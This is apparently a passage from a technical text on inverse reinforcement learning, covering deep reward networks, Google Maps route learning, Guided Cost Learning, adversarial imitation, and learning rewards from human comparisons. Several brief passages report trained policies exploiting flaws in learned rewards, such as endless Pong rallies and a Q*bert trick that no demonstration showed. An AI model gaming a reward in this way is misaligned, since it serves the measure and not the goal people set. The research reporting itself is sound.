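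The linear method did badly because being near the first colour is good or bad depending on the second. The network, which had two hidden layers, did much better. The main alternative was a *Gaussian process*, which estimates the reward of a state from the rewards of states with similar features. It produced a good reward from only a few demonstrations, while the network needed more to do as well. The network was also slightly more prone to overfitting when the researchers added irrelevant colours. However, the time the network takes to compute a reward does not depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas a Gaussian process gets slower as it stores more examples.

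Wulfmeier and colleagues designed *Binaryworld* to have a less regular reward. Each cell is randomly coloured blue or red, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if five are, and zero otherwise. Of the 512 possible blocks, 126 have a positive reward and 126 a negative one. Changing a single cell from red to blue can reverse the reward, and two blocks that differ in eight of their nine cells can have the same reward.

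Any method that relies on similar features having similar rewards fails here. The network learned the rule and did better than the Gaussian process, which gave inaccurate rewards to unseen colour patterns and needed many more demonstrations to do well. A third method, which builds features from logical "and" statements, did poorly because it would have needed a separate statement for each of the 512 patterns.

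Gaussian processes may still suit such rewards if they are stacked in layers. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, so that the first layers could rearrange the features before the last one compared them. On Binaryworld, the ordinary and layered versions both did well on the training map, but the layered one did clearly better on new maps. Jin and colleagues did not test a neural network, so their experiments don't show whether it would need less data than a layered Gaussian process.

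Wulfmeier and colleagues also ran tests in both worlds without the ready-made features. The input recorded only which object was in each cell, so a five-layer network with 3 by 3 filters had to compute the distances and counts. With more demonstrations, its performance approached that of the network with ready-made features, which were ideal for the task because the researchers had used them to define the reward.

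### Cost maps from a year of driving

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) ran their first large test on human behaviour, using a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes in England. Over a year, 13 people drove the cart for more than 120 km, and the researchers extracted over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each from these drives. The network's input was a grid of 25 by 25 metres with cells 25 cm wide. For each cell, laser scanners supplied the average height, the variation in height, and whether any scan had reached it.

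The researchers compared three networks with the hand-made cost map their vehicles already used. The *standard* network kept the full grid throughout. The *pooling* network summarised blocks of neighbouring cells, which helped where laser readings were sparse but lost precise positions. The *multi-scale* network did both in parallel and combined the results.

| | Standard | Pooling | Multi-scale | Hand-made |
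|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of human paths | 69.35 | 69.73 | 65.39 | 78.13 |
| Distance between predicted and human paths | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.284 |
| Drivable paths rejected | 47% | 100% | 21% | 44% |

Lower is better in every row. The distance is the *modified Hausdorff distance*, which averages how far the points on one path lie from the nearest points on the other. For the last row, the researchers set a cost threshold strict enough to reject a whole set of artificial paths that ran into obstacles, then counted how many real, collision-free paths it also rejected. All three networks predicted human paths better than the hand-made map, but only the multi-scale network was also better at telling collision-free paths from colliding ones.

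Tilting one scanner by a degree created false obstacles in the hand-made map, which then rejected 97% of drivable paths, compared with 53% for the multi-scale network. People had often driven over ground that produced these false readings, so the network could learn that such ground was passable.

The comparison probably makes the networks look somewhat better than they are. The trajectories overlap and the researchers split them into training and test sets at random, so some test scenes must closely resemble training scenes, an advantage the hand-made map did not have. The researchers also measured how well the maps predicted recorded driving, but did not use them to drive the cart. The learned costs were blurred around obstacles because drivers keep to the middle of a path, so the demonstrations contain little information about its edges. The researchers suggested adding artificial collision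 trajectories as negative examples.

### Google Maps

The largest application is the Google Maps route-preference function mentioned earlier. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The states are about 200 million road segments, the actions are turns from one segment to the next, and the demonstrations are the 110 million trips, with another 10 million for validation. An average car trip covers 9.7 km and about 100 segments. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and type of road.

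The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, the baseline matched the driver's route exactly in 42.8% of trips, and the learned reward did so in 49.6%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, in the nine metropolitan areas used for testing, the rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. These gains are the relative improvements of 16% and 24% quoted earlier.

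The neural network contributed little to this gain. Almost all of the model's 360 million parameters are separate corrections for individual links in the road graph. The neural part has about 144,000 parameters worldwide, in networks with two hidden layers of 18 units. Barnes and colleagues tested the components separately on car trips in the nine areas.

| Reward model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
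| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
| One correction per link | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one correction per link | 50.3% |

A correction for one road segment does not apply to a road that opens next year. A correction can also compensate for an error in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The trained model gave the gated segment a large positive correction, which produced a better route.

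The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so their routes partly reflect what Google Maps had suggested. An exact match is therefore an imperfect measure of what drivers prefer. Barnes (2023) reports in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the model also improved users' routes in live experiments, which avoid part of this problem.

Training on this scale took 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster, and several approximations:

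- Each region has its own reward model, which learns only from local trips. A region cannot be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the program has to consider every reasonable route between the two ends of a trip.
- The program merges any segment that has only one exit with the segment after it and adds their features together. For a neural network this changes the reward slightly. Together with a lossless rearrangement of busy junctions, it made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.
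- Soft value iteration covers only the next few turns around the driver's actual route. Beyond that horizon, the program assumes that the driver takes the single best path, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds cheaply.

With a horizon of ten turns, training was 70% faster than with full soft planning, and the results were slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan the same way, weighing many nearby options and only roughly estimating the rest. The accuracy gain over the next-best method was 0.2 percentage points for cars, so this is weak evidence about how drivers think.

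Full soft planning can also break down on a road network, because drivers could in principle go round in circles forever. If every junction offers two ways onward, each with a reward of −c, the number of routes doubles with each step while the weight of each route is multiplied by e⁻ᶜ. The total weight of all routes is finite only if c is greater than ln 2, about 0.69. Otherwise the partition function and the training loss are infinite. Barnes and colleagues proved the general condition for any road graph, and had to choose starting values and step sizes carefully to satisfy it. Shortening the horizon removes the problem.

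Inferring a reward is more practical for route planning than learning a policy, which would need separate action probabilities for every destination. Google computes the reward of every link once and stores it, and a fast search then finds the best path to any destination.

### Later work on robots

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) used the same error signal in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* to train cost maps on about an hour of driving in an all-terrain vehicle. On a 1.6 km course, a safety driver had to step in 7 times with a map based only on obstacle height, and 3 or 4 times with the learned maps. A weighted sum of twelve hand-chosen features predicted human paths almost as well as the best network, with a distance of 1.85 compared with the network's 1.79.

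Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, found that the difference in visits alone was not enough to train a large network on four hours of driving data. On held-out parts of the main site, a large network trained only on this signal missed the human path by 1.77, while a small one missed it by 1.52. The large network's error fell to 1.39 when it was also trained to fill in the unseen parts of the map, with later sensor readings as the answers. At a second site, however, a hand-written cost formula did just as well after its coefficients were tuned with the same signal. On a 1.4 km snowy course, the small network needed 4 interventions, the large one 2, and the tuned formula 1. Allowing for uncertainty in the costs reduced the large network's count to 1, with no collisions. These counts are too small to rank the tuned formula and the two versions of the large network.

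A few hours of driving seem to be enough to tune a handful of coefficients, but a large network also needs other sources of information. Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, used vision models trained on internet images and asked people to mark bad alternatives to the demonstrated paths. Across six urban environments, their robot needed 70% fewer interventions than existing methods, and it completed a 2 km route in an unfamiliar area with only one intervention. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had only 15 demonstrations to teach a robot what to do when it meets a person at a narrow doorway. They generated extra paths from nearby starting points and penalised abrupt differences in reward between neighbouring cells. The robot learned to give way, though only in simulation.

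### Planning at every update

Like most methods of inferring a reward, this one has to solve a planning problem before every update. This is practical on a grid with a few thousand cells. In the off-road comparison by Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, two earlier methods took 0.9 and 2.0 seconds per training example. Replacing exact planning with simulated drives reduced this to 0.3 seconds and also captured the constraint that a vehicle cannot turn on the spot, which a simple grid omits.

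A robot arm has too many states to list. Dividing the range of each of seven joints into 20 positions gives 1.28 billion states, and including 20 speeds per joint gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The engineer would also need to know the dynamics of everything the arm touches, including the coffee sloshing in the cup.

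## Training a reward network when the dynamics are unknown

The partition function Z is hard to compute for a robot arm because it sums exp(return) over every possible trajectory. In one of the experiments below, the state has 40 dimensions and a run lasts 100 time steps, so a trajectory has 4,000 dimensions, not counting the motor commands. Without the dynamics, the engineer also cannot tell which trajectories the arm could follow. But the robot can carry out trajectories and record them, and a program can estimate Z from the recordings.

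### Estimating the partition function from samples

The standard technique is *importance sampling*. Suppose the robot produces M trajectories by running a policy with some randomness in it, and q(τ) is the probability that this policy produces trajectory τ. Then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory. Otherwise, a trajectory that the policy produces twice as often would count twice as much. If outcomes are partly random, the same transition probabilities appear in both the model's formula and q, so they cancel.

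For the kitchen returns of 1, 2 and 0, Z is 11.11. If the robot picks the three routes equally often, the ratios are 8.15 for the rug, 22.17 for the tiles and 3 for the gap, and they average 11.11. If the robot instead takes the tiles only 2% of the time and splits the other trips evenly between the rug and the gap, the ratio for the tiles becomes 369. The estimate is still right on average, but it varies widely between batches. In batches of ten trips, 82% contain no trip over the tiles and give a value near 3.8, while a batch with one such trip gives about 40.

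The best q is proportional to exp(return). Every ratio is then exactly 11.11, so a single trip is enough. However, that q is the behaviour the model predicts under the current reward, and finding it requires solving the planning problem the engineer wanted to avoid.

### Guided Cost Learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach this ideal q gradually, by training the reward network and the sampling policy together. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, but the formulas here use rewards. The loss is the negative average log-probability of the N demonstrations, with the estimate in place of Z:

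L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) + log[(1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)]

The first sum runs over demonstrations and the second over the robot's samples. Writing wⱼ for exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ), the direction that improves the fit is

−∂L/∂θ = (1/N) Σ ∂R(τᵢ)/∂θ − Σ (wⱼ/Σw) ∂R(τⱼ)/∂θ

This is the observed-minus-expected rule from the previous section, with a weighted average over samples instead of the exact expected visits. Training repeats three steps:

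1. The robot runs its current policy a few times (five in the simulated tests), and the program adds the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
2. The program updates the reward network on small batches of demonstrations and samples.
3. The program improves the policy under the updated reward, with a bonus for entropy and a limit on how far the policy can change in one round.

As the policy improves, it produces more of the trajectories that score highly under the current reward, and these make up most of Z. Earlier methods solved a planning problem inside every reward update, whereas Guided Cost Learning updates the reward inside a single policy search. For step 3, the program fits a simple linear model of the dynamics to the latest trajectories. The model is accurate only near those trajectories, which is one reason for limiting the change.

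Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to each small batch of samples. If a batch contains nothing like the demonstrations, the network can raise the demonstrations' reward without limit and without changing the estimate of Z. In practice, this frequently made the loss unbounded. The probability that a person produces a given demonstration is unknown, so the researchers estimated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

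### Fixed samples and missing weights

Earlier methods also estimated Z from samples, but drew them from a fixed distribution, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues compared two of these methods with their own, Guided Cost Learning, on three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-jointed arm, and pushing a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-jointed arm. More samples generally did not help the older methods, because they came from the same distribution and missed the same trajectories. Guided Cost Learning could generally learn harder tasks than the older methods.

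Some earlier work left out the division by q. Suppose the robot in the kitchen already takes the three routes in the same 2–7–1 proportions as people. Without the division, giving all three routes the same reward fits perfectly, because the samples already match the human split. The learned reward therefore reflects people's preferences less as the robot gets better at imitating them.

Finn and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a simulated point mass and 40 demonstrations from known distributions. With the weights, the method came close to the true distribution of trajectories. Without them, the model got the average path about right but greatly overestimated how much paths vary. With the weights but without the entropy bonus from step 3, the paths did not vary at all.

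### Placing a plate and pouring almonds

The main test used the PR2, a research robot with seven-jointed arms, controlled through motor torques. People gave demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. The main text reports 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but the appendix lists 20 for the first task and 30 for the second.

In the first task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. A hand-written cost had produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate. In the second task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only through features computed from camera images. The researchers put 15 almonds in the first cup and measured the percentage that landed in the target cup, averaged over two target positions. They compared their method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the better of the two older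 methods in simulation.

| | Older method | Policy trained together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in the rack, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds in the cup, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds in the cup, affine cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The *affine* cost was computed from the raw inputs without any hidden layers, and its failure shows that pouring needed a more flexible function.

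The drop from 84.7% to 34% suggests that the robot learned to pour without learning a reusable reward for pouring. During joint training, the network only has to rank the trajectories that the policy is currently producing, and further training corrects its scores when the policy produces new ones. A new policy trained on the finished cost passes through trajectories that were never sampled. Their scores may be arbitrary, and the cost is no longer updated to correct them. Finn and colleagues say that for complex motions the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

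The plate cost, by contrast, also worked for other slots in the rack. This may have been easier because the cost network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so its inputs were similar for new and old slots. For pouring, the network had to infer the cup's position from the camera features, and a few dozen demonstrations were too few for it to do this reliably.

### The reward network as a discriminator

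A *generative adversarial network* trains two neural networks against each other. A *generator* produces imitations of some data, such as photographs, and a *discriminator* outputs the probability D that an example is real. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from imitations, while the generator learns to produce imitations that receive a high D. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that Guided Cost Learning is a special case in which the demonstrations are the real data and the robot's policy is the generator.

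If people produce a trajectory with probability p and the robot with probability q, and the discriminator sees equal numbers from each, its best possible output is p/(p + q). The program already knows q, because it runs the policy, so the network has to supply only p. Under the maximum-entropy model, p is exp(R)/Z. Writing f for R − log Z, where training treats log Z as one more adjustable number, gives

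D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + q(τ))

The discriminator's loss is −E_human[log D] − E_robot[log(1 − D)]. Differentiating it gives the direction of improvement:

E_human[(1 − D) ∂f/∂θ] − E_robot[D ∂f/∂θ]

Demonstrations that the discriminator mistakes for the robot's work push f up, and robot trajectories that it mistakes for human ones push f down. Written as sums over all trajectories, this is

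Σ p ∂f/∂θ − Σ [(p + q) / (exp(f) + q)] exp(f) ∂f/∂θ

Once exp(f) is close to p, the fraction in square brackets is close to 1, leaving the observed average minus the average expected under the model. Finn and colleagues proved that the match with Guided Cost Learning is exact when half the samples are demonstrations and their probabilities come from the current model.

Training adjusts the policy to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log q. The average of this quantity over the robot's own trajectories is the expected return plus the policy's entropy, minus a constant, so the objective matches step 3 of Guided Cost Learning.

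In the kitchen, suppose the robot first chooses the three routes equally often and later matches the human log.

| | A (rug) | B (tiles) | C (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of trips | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Best D while the robot chooses equally | 0.375 | 0.677 | 0.231 |
| Best D once the robot matches people | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f in both cases | −1.61 | −0.36 | −2.30 |

At the end of training, the discriminator does no better than chance, but f still scores the tiles 1.25 above the rug and 1.95 above the gap, the same differences as in the earlier fits. These differences remain because the formula accounts for the robot's behaviour separately, through q.

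### Imitation without a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) questions the need to infer a reward when the goal is only to act like the expert. It proves that inferring an unrestricted reward and then training a policy on it gives a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. The paper's method, GAIL, aims to match these frequencies directly. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier of states and actions that does not have the policy's known probabilities built in.

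This classifier's output shows only where the robot's behaviour currently differs from the expert's. In the kitchen, log D − log(1 − D) for the tiles starts at 0.74, because the robot uses them too little, and falls to 0 once it uses them as often as people do. At that point D is one half for every route, so a new robot trained on the final classifier would receive the same reward for the tiles as for the gap.

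GAIL works well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks with demonstrations from trained policies, and it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid body it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task. GAIL also required about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward, which would be hard to do on a physical robot.

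Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first tests of the discriminator that keeps f. On whole trajectories it overfitted and did badly. With a simulated four-legged "ant", it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. Their method, AIRL, judges one action at a time instead:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

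This version scored 1,239. But the best f for single actions is the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Fu and colleagues therefore added a shaping term, described later.

Training a new policy from scratch on a saved reward tests whether the reward is usable. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with one demonstration. Policies reached 96% of the expert's return with rewards from a sample-based maximum-entropy method, and 102% with rewards from their own method, which adjusts the reward directly to match the expert's state visits. AIRL's reward gave −3%. However, AIRL had reached only 19% in the original training, even after extensive tuning, so this result is better evidence that its training was unstable than that f can't be reused.

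### Why the two-player loop is unstable

Suppose the program picks whichever reward best separates people's behaviour from the robot's current policy, then trains the policy fully on that reward. If the robot takes the tiles on fewer than 70% of its trips, the program gives the tiles as much reward as possible. The robot then takes the tiles every time, which is more often than people do, so the next reward penalises the tiles and the robot stops taking them.

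Smaller steps dampen this swing. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the game for bounded rewards that are weighted sums of features. Over K rounds, the reward player's total shortfall against the best fixed reward grows only as √K, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The policy player needs a similar guarantee. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) warns that with neural networks, the alternating updates can fail to converge, collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour, or settle at a poor solution.

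The discriminator can also become too good. If every human delivery is smooth and every robot delivery is jerky, D is close to 0 for everything the robot does, so the robot learns little about which of its jerky deliveries were better. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) lists such perfect discrimination among the causes of instability. In its experiments, the rewards remained unstable even when the policy was paused, keeping the robot's behaviour the same, while the discriminator continued training.

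A discriminator that lags behind the policy causes problems too, because the policy can exploit its errors. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models, uses common remedies: keeping examples from earlier rounds, updating the discriminator several times per policy update, and clipping extreme rewards. Another option is to change the formula that turns D into a reward. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), AIRL's formula rewards the policy for actions it takes less often than the expert and penalises it equally for those it takes more often, while GAIL's formula only encourages the underused actions.

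### Limiting how far the reward can move

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, control the size of each reward update. They start from the fact that, apart from a constant, the log-probability of the demonstrations equals the gap between the expert's return and that of the best policy for the current reward, with an entropy bonus included in the policy's return. Calculating this gap for a new reward would require a new policy. They therefore keep the old policy and use the approximation

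ℓ_old(θ) = J(expert, r_θ) − J(old policy, r_θ)

where J is the expected return. Their theorem bounds the error of this approximation:

ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ_old(θ_new) − Cε

Here ε is the largest change in the reward for any state-action pair, and C is a constant that depends on the discount, the number of actions and the size of the rewards. Each update maximises the right-hand side. The bound is exact when the reward does not change, so the update cannot make the demonstrations less probable. This guarantee assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards and a policy that is exactly optimal for each reward.

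The guarantee is of little use in practice because C is so large. A change of at most ε in every reward can raise ℓ_old by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), since each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). The penalty Cε is larger than that for any change, so the safest update is always to leave the reward unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large to be useful. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with an adjustable penalty that keeps the change in reward near a chosen size. This is a sensible way to limit the step, but the guarantee does not apply to PIRO.

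The PIRO experiments used nine simulated tasks, with one demonstration for most of them and ten for the pen task. The table shows the true return of the policy trained alongside the reward. The maximum-likelihood method, an earlier non-adversarial approach, alternates one round of policy improvement with one small reward update.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | Maximum likelihood | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
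| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Turning a pen with a robotic hand | 1,063 | −9 | −594 | −251 | 254 |

On Ant and Humanoid, the maximum-likelihood method achieved most of the improvement over GAIL and AIRL without the trust region. The trust region helped most in the mazes, where the other methods mostly failed. The pen task, which uses human demonstrations, remained far from solved.

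A method's score depends heavily on who runs it. Ni and colleagues reported that their own method reached about 94% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah with one demonstration. Chen and colleagues ran the same method on the same demonstrations, and it scored −0.7, while the expert scored 12,266. A low score for a rival method may therefore reflect its settings or implementation more than its idea.

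Chen and colleagues also tested whether rewards learned with PIRO could be reused. They trained a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, then used it to train a new policy with wind added. The new policy generally landed well, with some failures. PIRO requires new runs of the current policy for every reward update and a reliable way of improving that policy.

### Inferring a distribution over rewards

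All of these methods return a single reward function, even when the demonstrations support several. In the earlier detour example, an estimate of −1 for the tiles sends the robot over them. A value of −1.2 would fit the demonstrations almost as well but would send the robot across the rug, and nothing in the output indicates this.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes QVIRL, which estimates a probability distribution over rewards. Earlier Bayesian methods mostly did this by drawing thousands of candidate rewards, which is too slow for large problems. QVIRL instead trains a network to output a mean and a spread for each action's Q-value, which is the return expected from taking that action and then acting optimally. The network also estimates how the uncertainties of different Q-values are related.

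Working with Q-values avoids planning, because a program can calculate the reward from them in one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In the kitchen of the first section, stepping onto the tiles has a Q-value of 8 and the best action from there has a Q-value of 10, so the reward is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. When the dynamics are unknown, the program uses next states recorded in the demonstrations or in the robot's own runs. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable under the Boltzmann model while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior. It uses approximations for both the maximum and the action probabilities, because neither has an exact formula when the Q-values are uncertain.

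In 100 random gridworlds with five short demonstrations each, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an earlier variational method. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100, QVIRL's policies averaged 70.8, compared with 75.4 for a slow sampling method used as the reference.

QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, with 20 demonstrations each. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives only a single estimate. In a simulated lunar lander, using QVIRL's uncertainty to choose where to ask for the next demonstration worked substantially better than choosing at random.

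QVIRL, as tested, compares a finite list of actions, so it cannot be applied directly to the continuous torques of a robot arm. The gridworld experts were also simulated and followed the Boltzmann model with a known β. People may choose differently, so these experiments do not show how accurate the intervals would be for them.

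## Learning from labelled behaviour: comparisons and known rewards

The methods described so far treat a demonstration as something a person chose to do, more or less well. If most of the demonstrations are bad, the inferred reward favours bad behaviour. Labels remove the need for mostly good demonstrations, because a delivery that someone has marked as worse than another shows the robot what to avoid.

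This section covers three kinds of label. A *comparison* identifies the better of two trajectories. A *success label* records whether a run achieved its goal. A *reward label* gives the true reward of a state, so the experimenter must know the reward function to provide it.

### The loss for comparisons

Suppose a person watches two deliveries, τ₁ and τ₂, and picks the better one. The reward network scores every step, and the sum of the scores along a delivery is its return R. The Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1 gives

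P(τ₁ preferred) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Statisticians know this as the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same idea. As in the earlier comparison of routes A and B, returns of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the loss is the negative log-probability of each choice, added up over all the comparisons:

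L(θ) = −Σ log P(the delivery the person preferred)

With returns of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the first delivery and 1.31 if they preferred the second. For a single comparison, the direction that improves the fit is

−∂L/∂θ = (1 − P) × [∂R(preferred)/∂θ − ∂R(other)/∂θ]

where P is the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. If the tiles and the rug both start at 0 and the person prefers the tiles, P is 0.5. One step of size 1 raises the tiles by 0.5 and lowers the rug by 0.5. P is then 73%, and the next correction is only 0.27.

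This is the observed-minus-expected rule again, but the partition function now sums over two trajectories instead of every possible one. Fitting the reward is therefore an ordinary classification problem that requires no planning, dynamics model or new robot runs. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any set of plain demonstrations, predicts 50% for every comparison and so fits worse than any reward that ranks the pairs correctly. But if every answer favours the same trajectory in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two returns grows, so the engineer must limit the size of the weights or stop training early.

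### Comparing clips while the robot learns

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train neural networks on tasks that people could judge but not necessarily demonstrate. While the robot improved its policy under the current reward network, people compared pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, and the program refitted the network to their answers. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer.

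For simulated robots, the reward network had two hidden layers of 64 units. For Atari video games, it had four convolutional layers and took the last four frames of the screen as input. The program trained three such networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. It asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. When two returns differ by 5, this assumption lowers the predicted probability of a right answer from 99.3% to 94.4%, so a single mistaken answer distorts the fit less.

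On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 error-free comparisons computed from the true reward brought the robots close to the performance of reinforcement learning with that reward. The same number of human comparisons was typically almost as useful. In the "ant" task, human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. With human answers, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

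The method also taught behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the network learned only part of the reward, because the policy later reached situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varies widely.

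### Ranking poor demonstrations

Asking people questions throughout training takes up their time. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) collected all the labels in advance, as a ranking of demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, fits a reward function to the ranking and then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

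The policy can outperform every demonstration. Suppose three people deliver coffee, spilling it once, twice and three times, and someone ranks the deliveries from fewest spills to most. A network that penalises each spill fits this ranking, and it gives the highest return to a delivery with no spills, which nobody demonstrated. But a trend in the ranking may not hold beyond the demonstrations. If all three people walked slowly and the faster deliveries ranked higher, a network that rewards speed would fit the ranking, but it would also favour running with hot coffee over walking.

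For the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues took 12 complete games played by programs at different stages of training and ranked them by true score. The ranking provides only 66 comparisons, too few to train a network on images, so they took 6,000 pairs of excerpts from the games, each excerpt 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the one from the higher-ranked game as better. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a bad game can contain a good moment. The excerpt from the higher-ranked game never started earlier than the other, which encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. They hid the score and the number of lives left from the network.

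In a second test, crowd workers compared the games in pairs, and the majority of six answers became the label for each pair. The table shows the true score of the best policy from three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
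| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it used the true ranking, and in five when it used the crowd workers' labels, which were right for 59% to 88% of pairs. GAIL never matched the best demonstration, even though it had better training data.

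A policy can score well even when the network has inferred the wrong reward. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly for games that scored higher than the demonstrations. The policy did well because it found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the network learned to assign more reward to long games than to winning ones.

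A simulated two-legged "cheetah" travelled 46.9 units after training on demonstrations that reached 12.5 at most. The one clear failure among the simulated robots was the ant, which travelled only 7.3 units after training on demonstrations that reached 54.6. On human demonstrations from novice players, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games and failed in two that involve finding a way through a maze. Ranking demonstrations only by when a learner produced them, on the assumption that later ones are better, worked about as well as the true ranking in most of the robot tests.

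### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The Bradley-Terry loss, as used here, assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger sum, called the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the second, a car avoids an imminent crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty for touching the wall, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

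Their alternative is based on *regret*, the return lost by not acting optimally. For one step it is

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

where V\*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and a clip with less regret is more likely to be preferred. Regret with the sign reversed is the *optimal advantage*.

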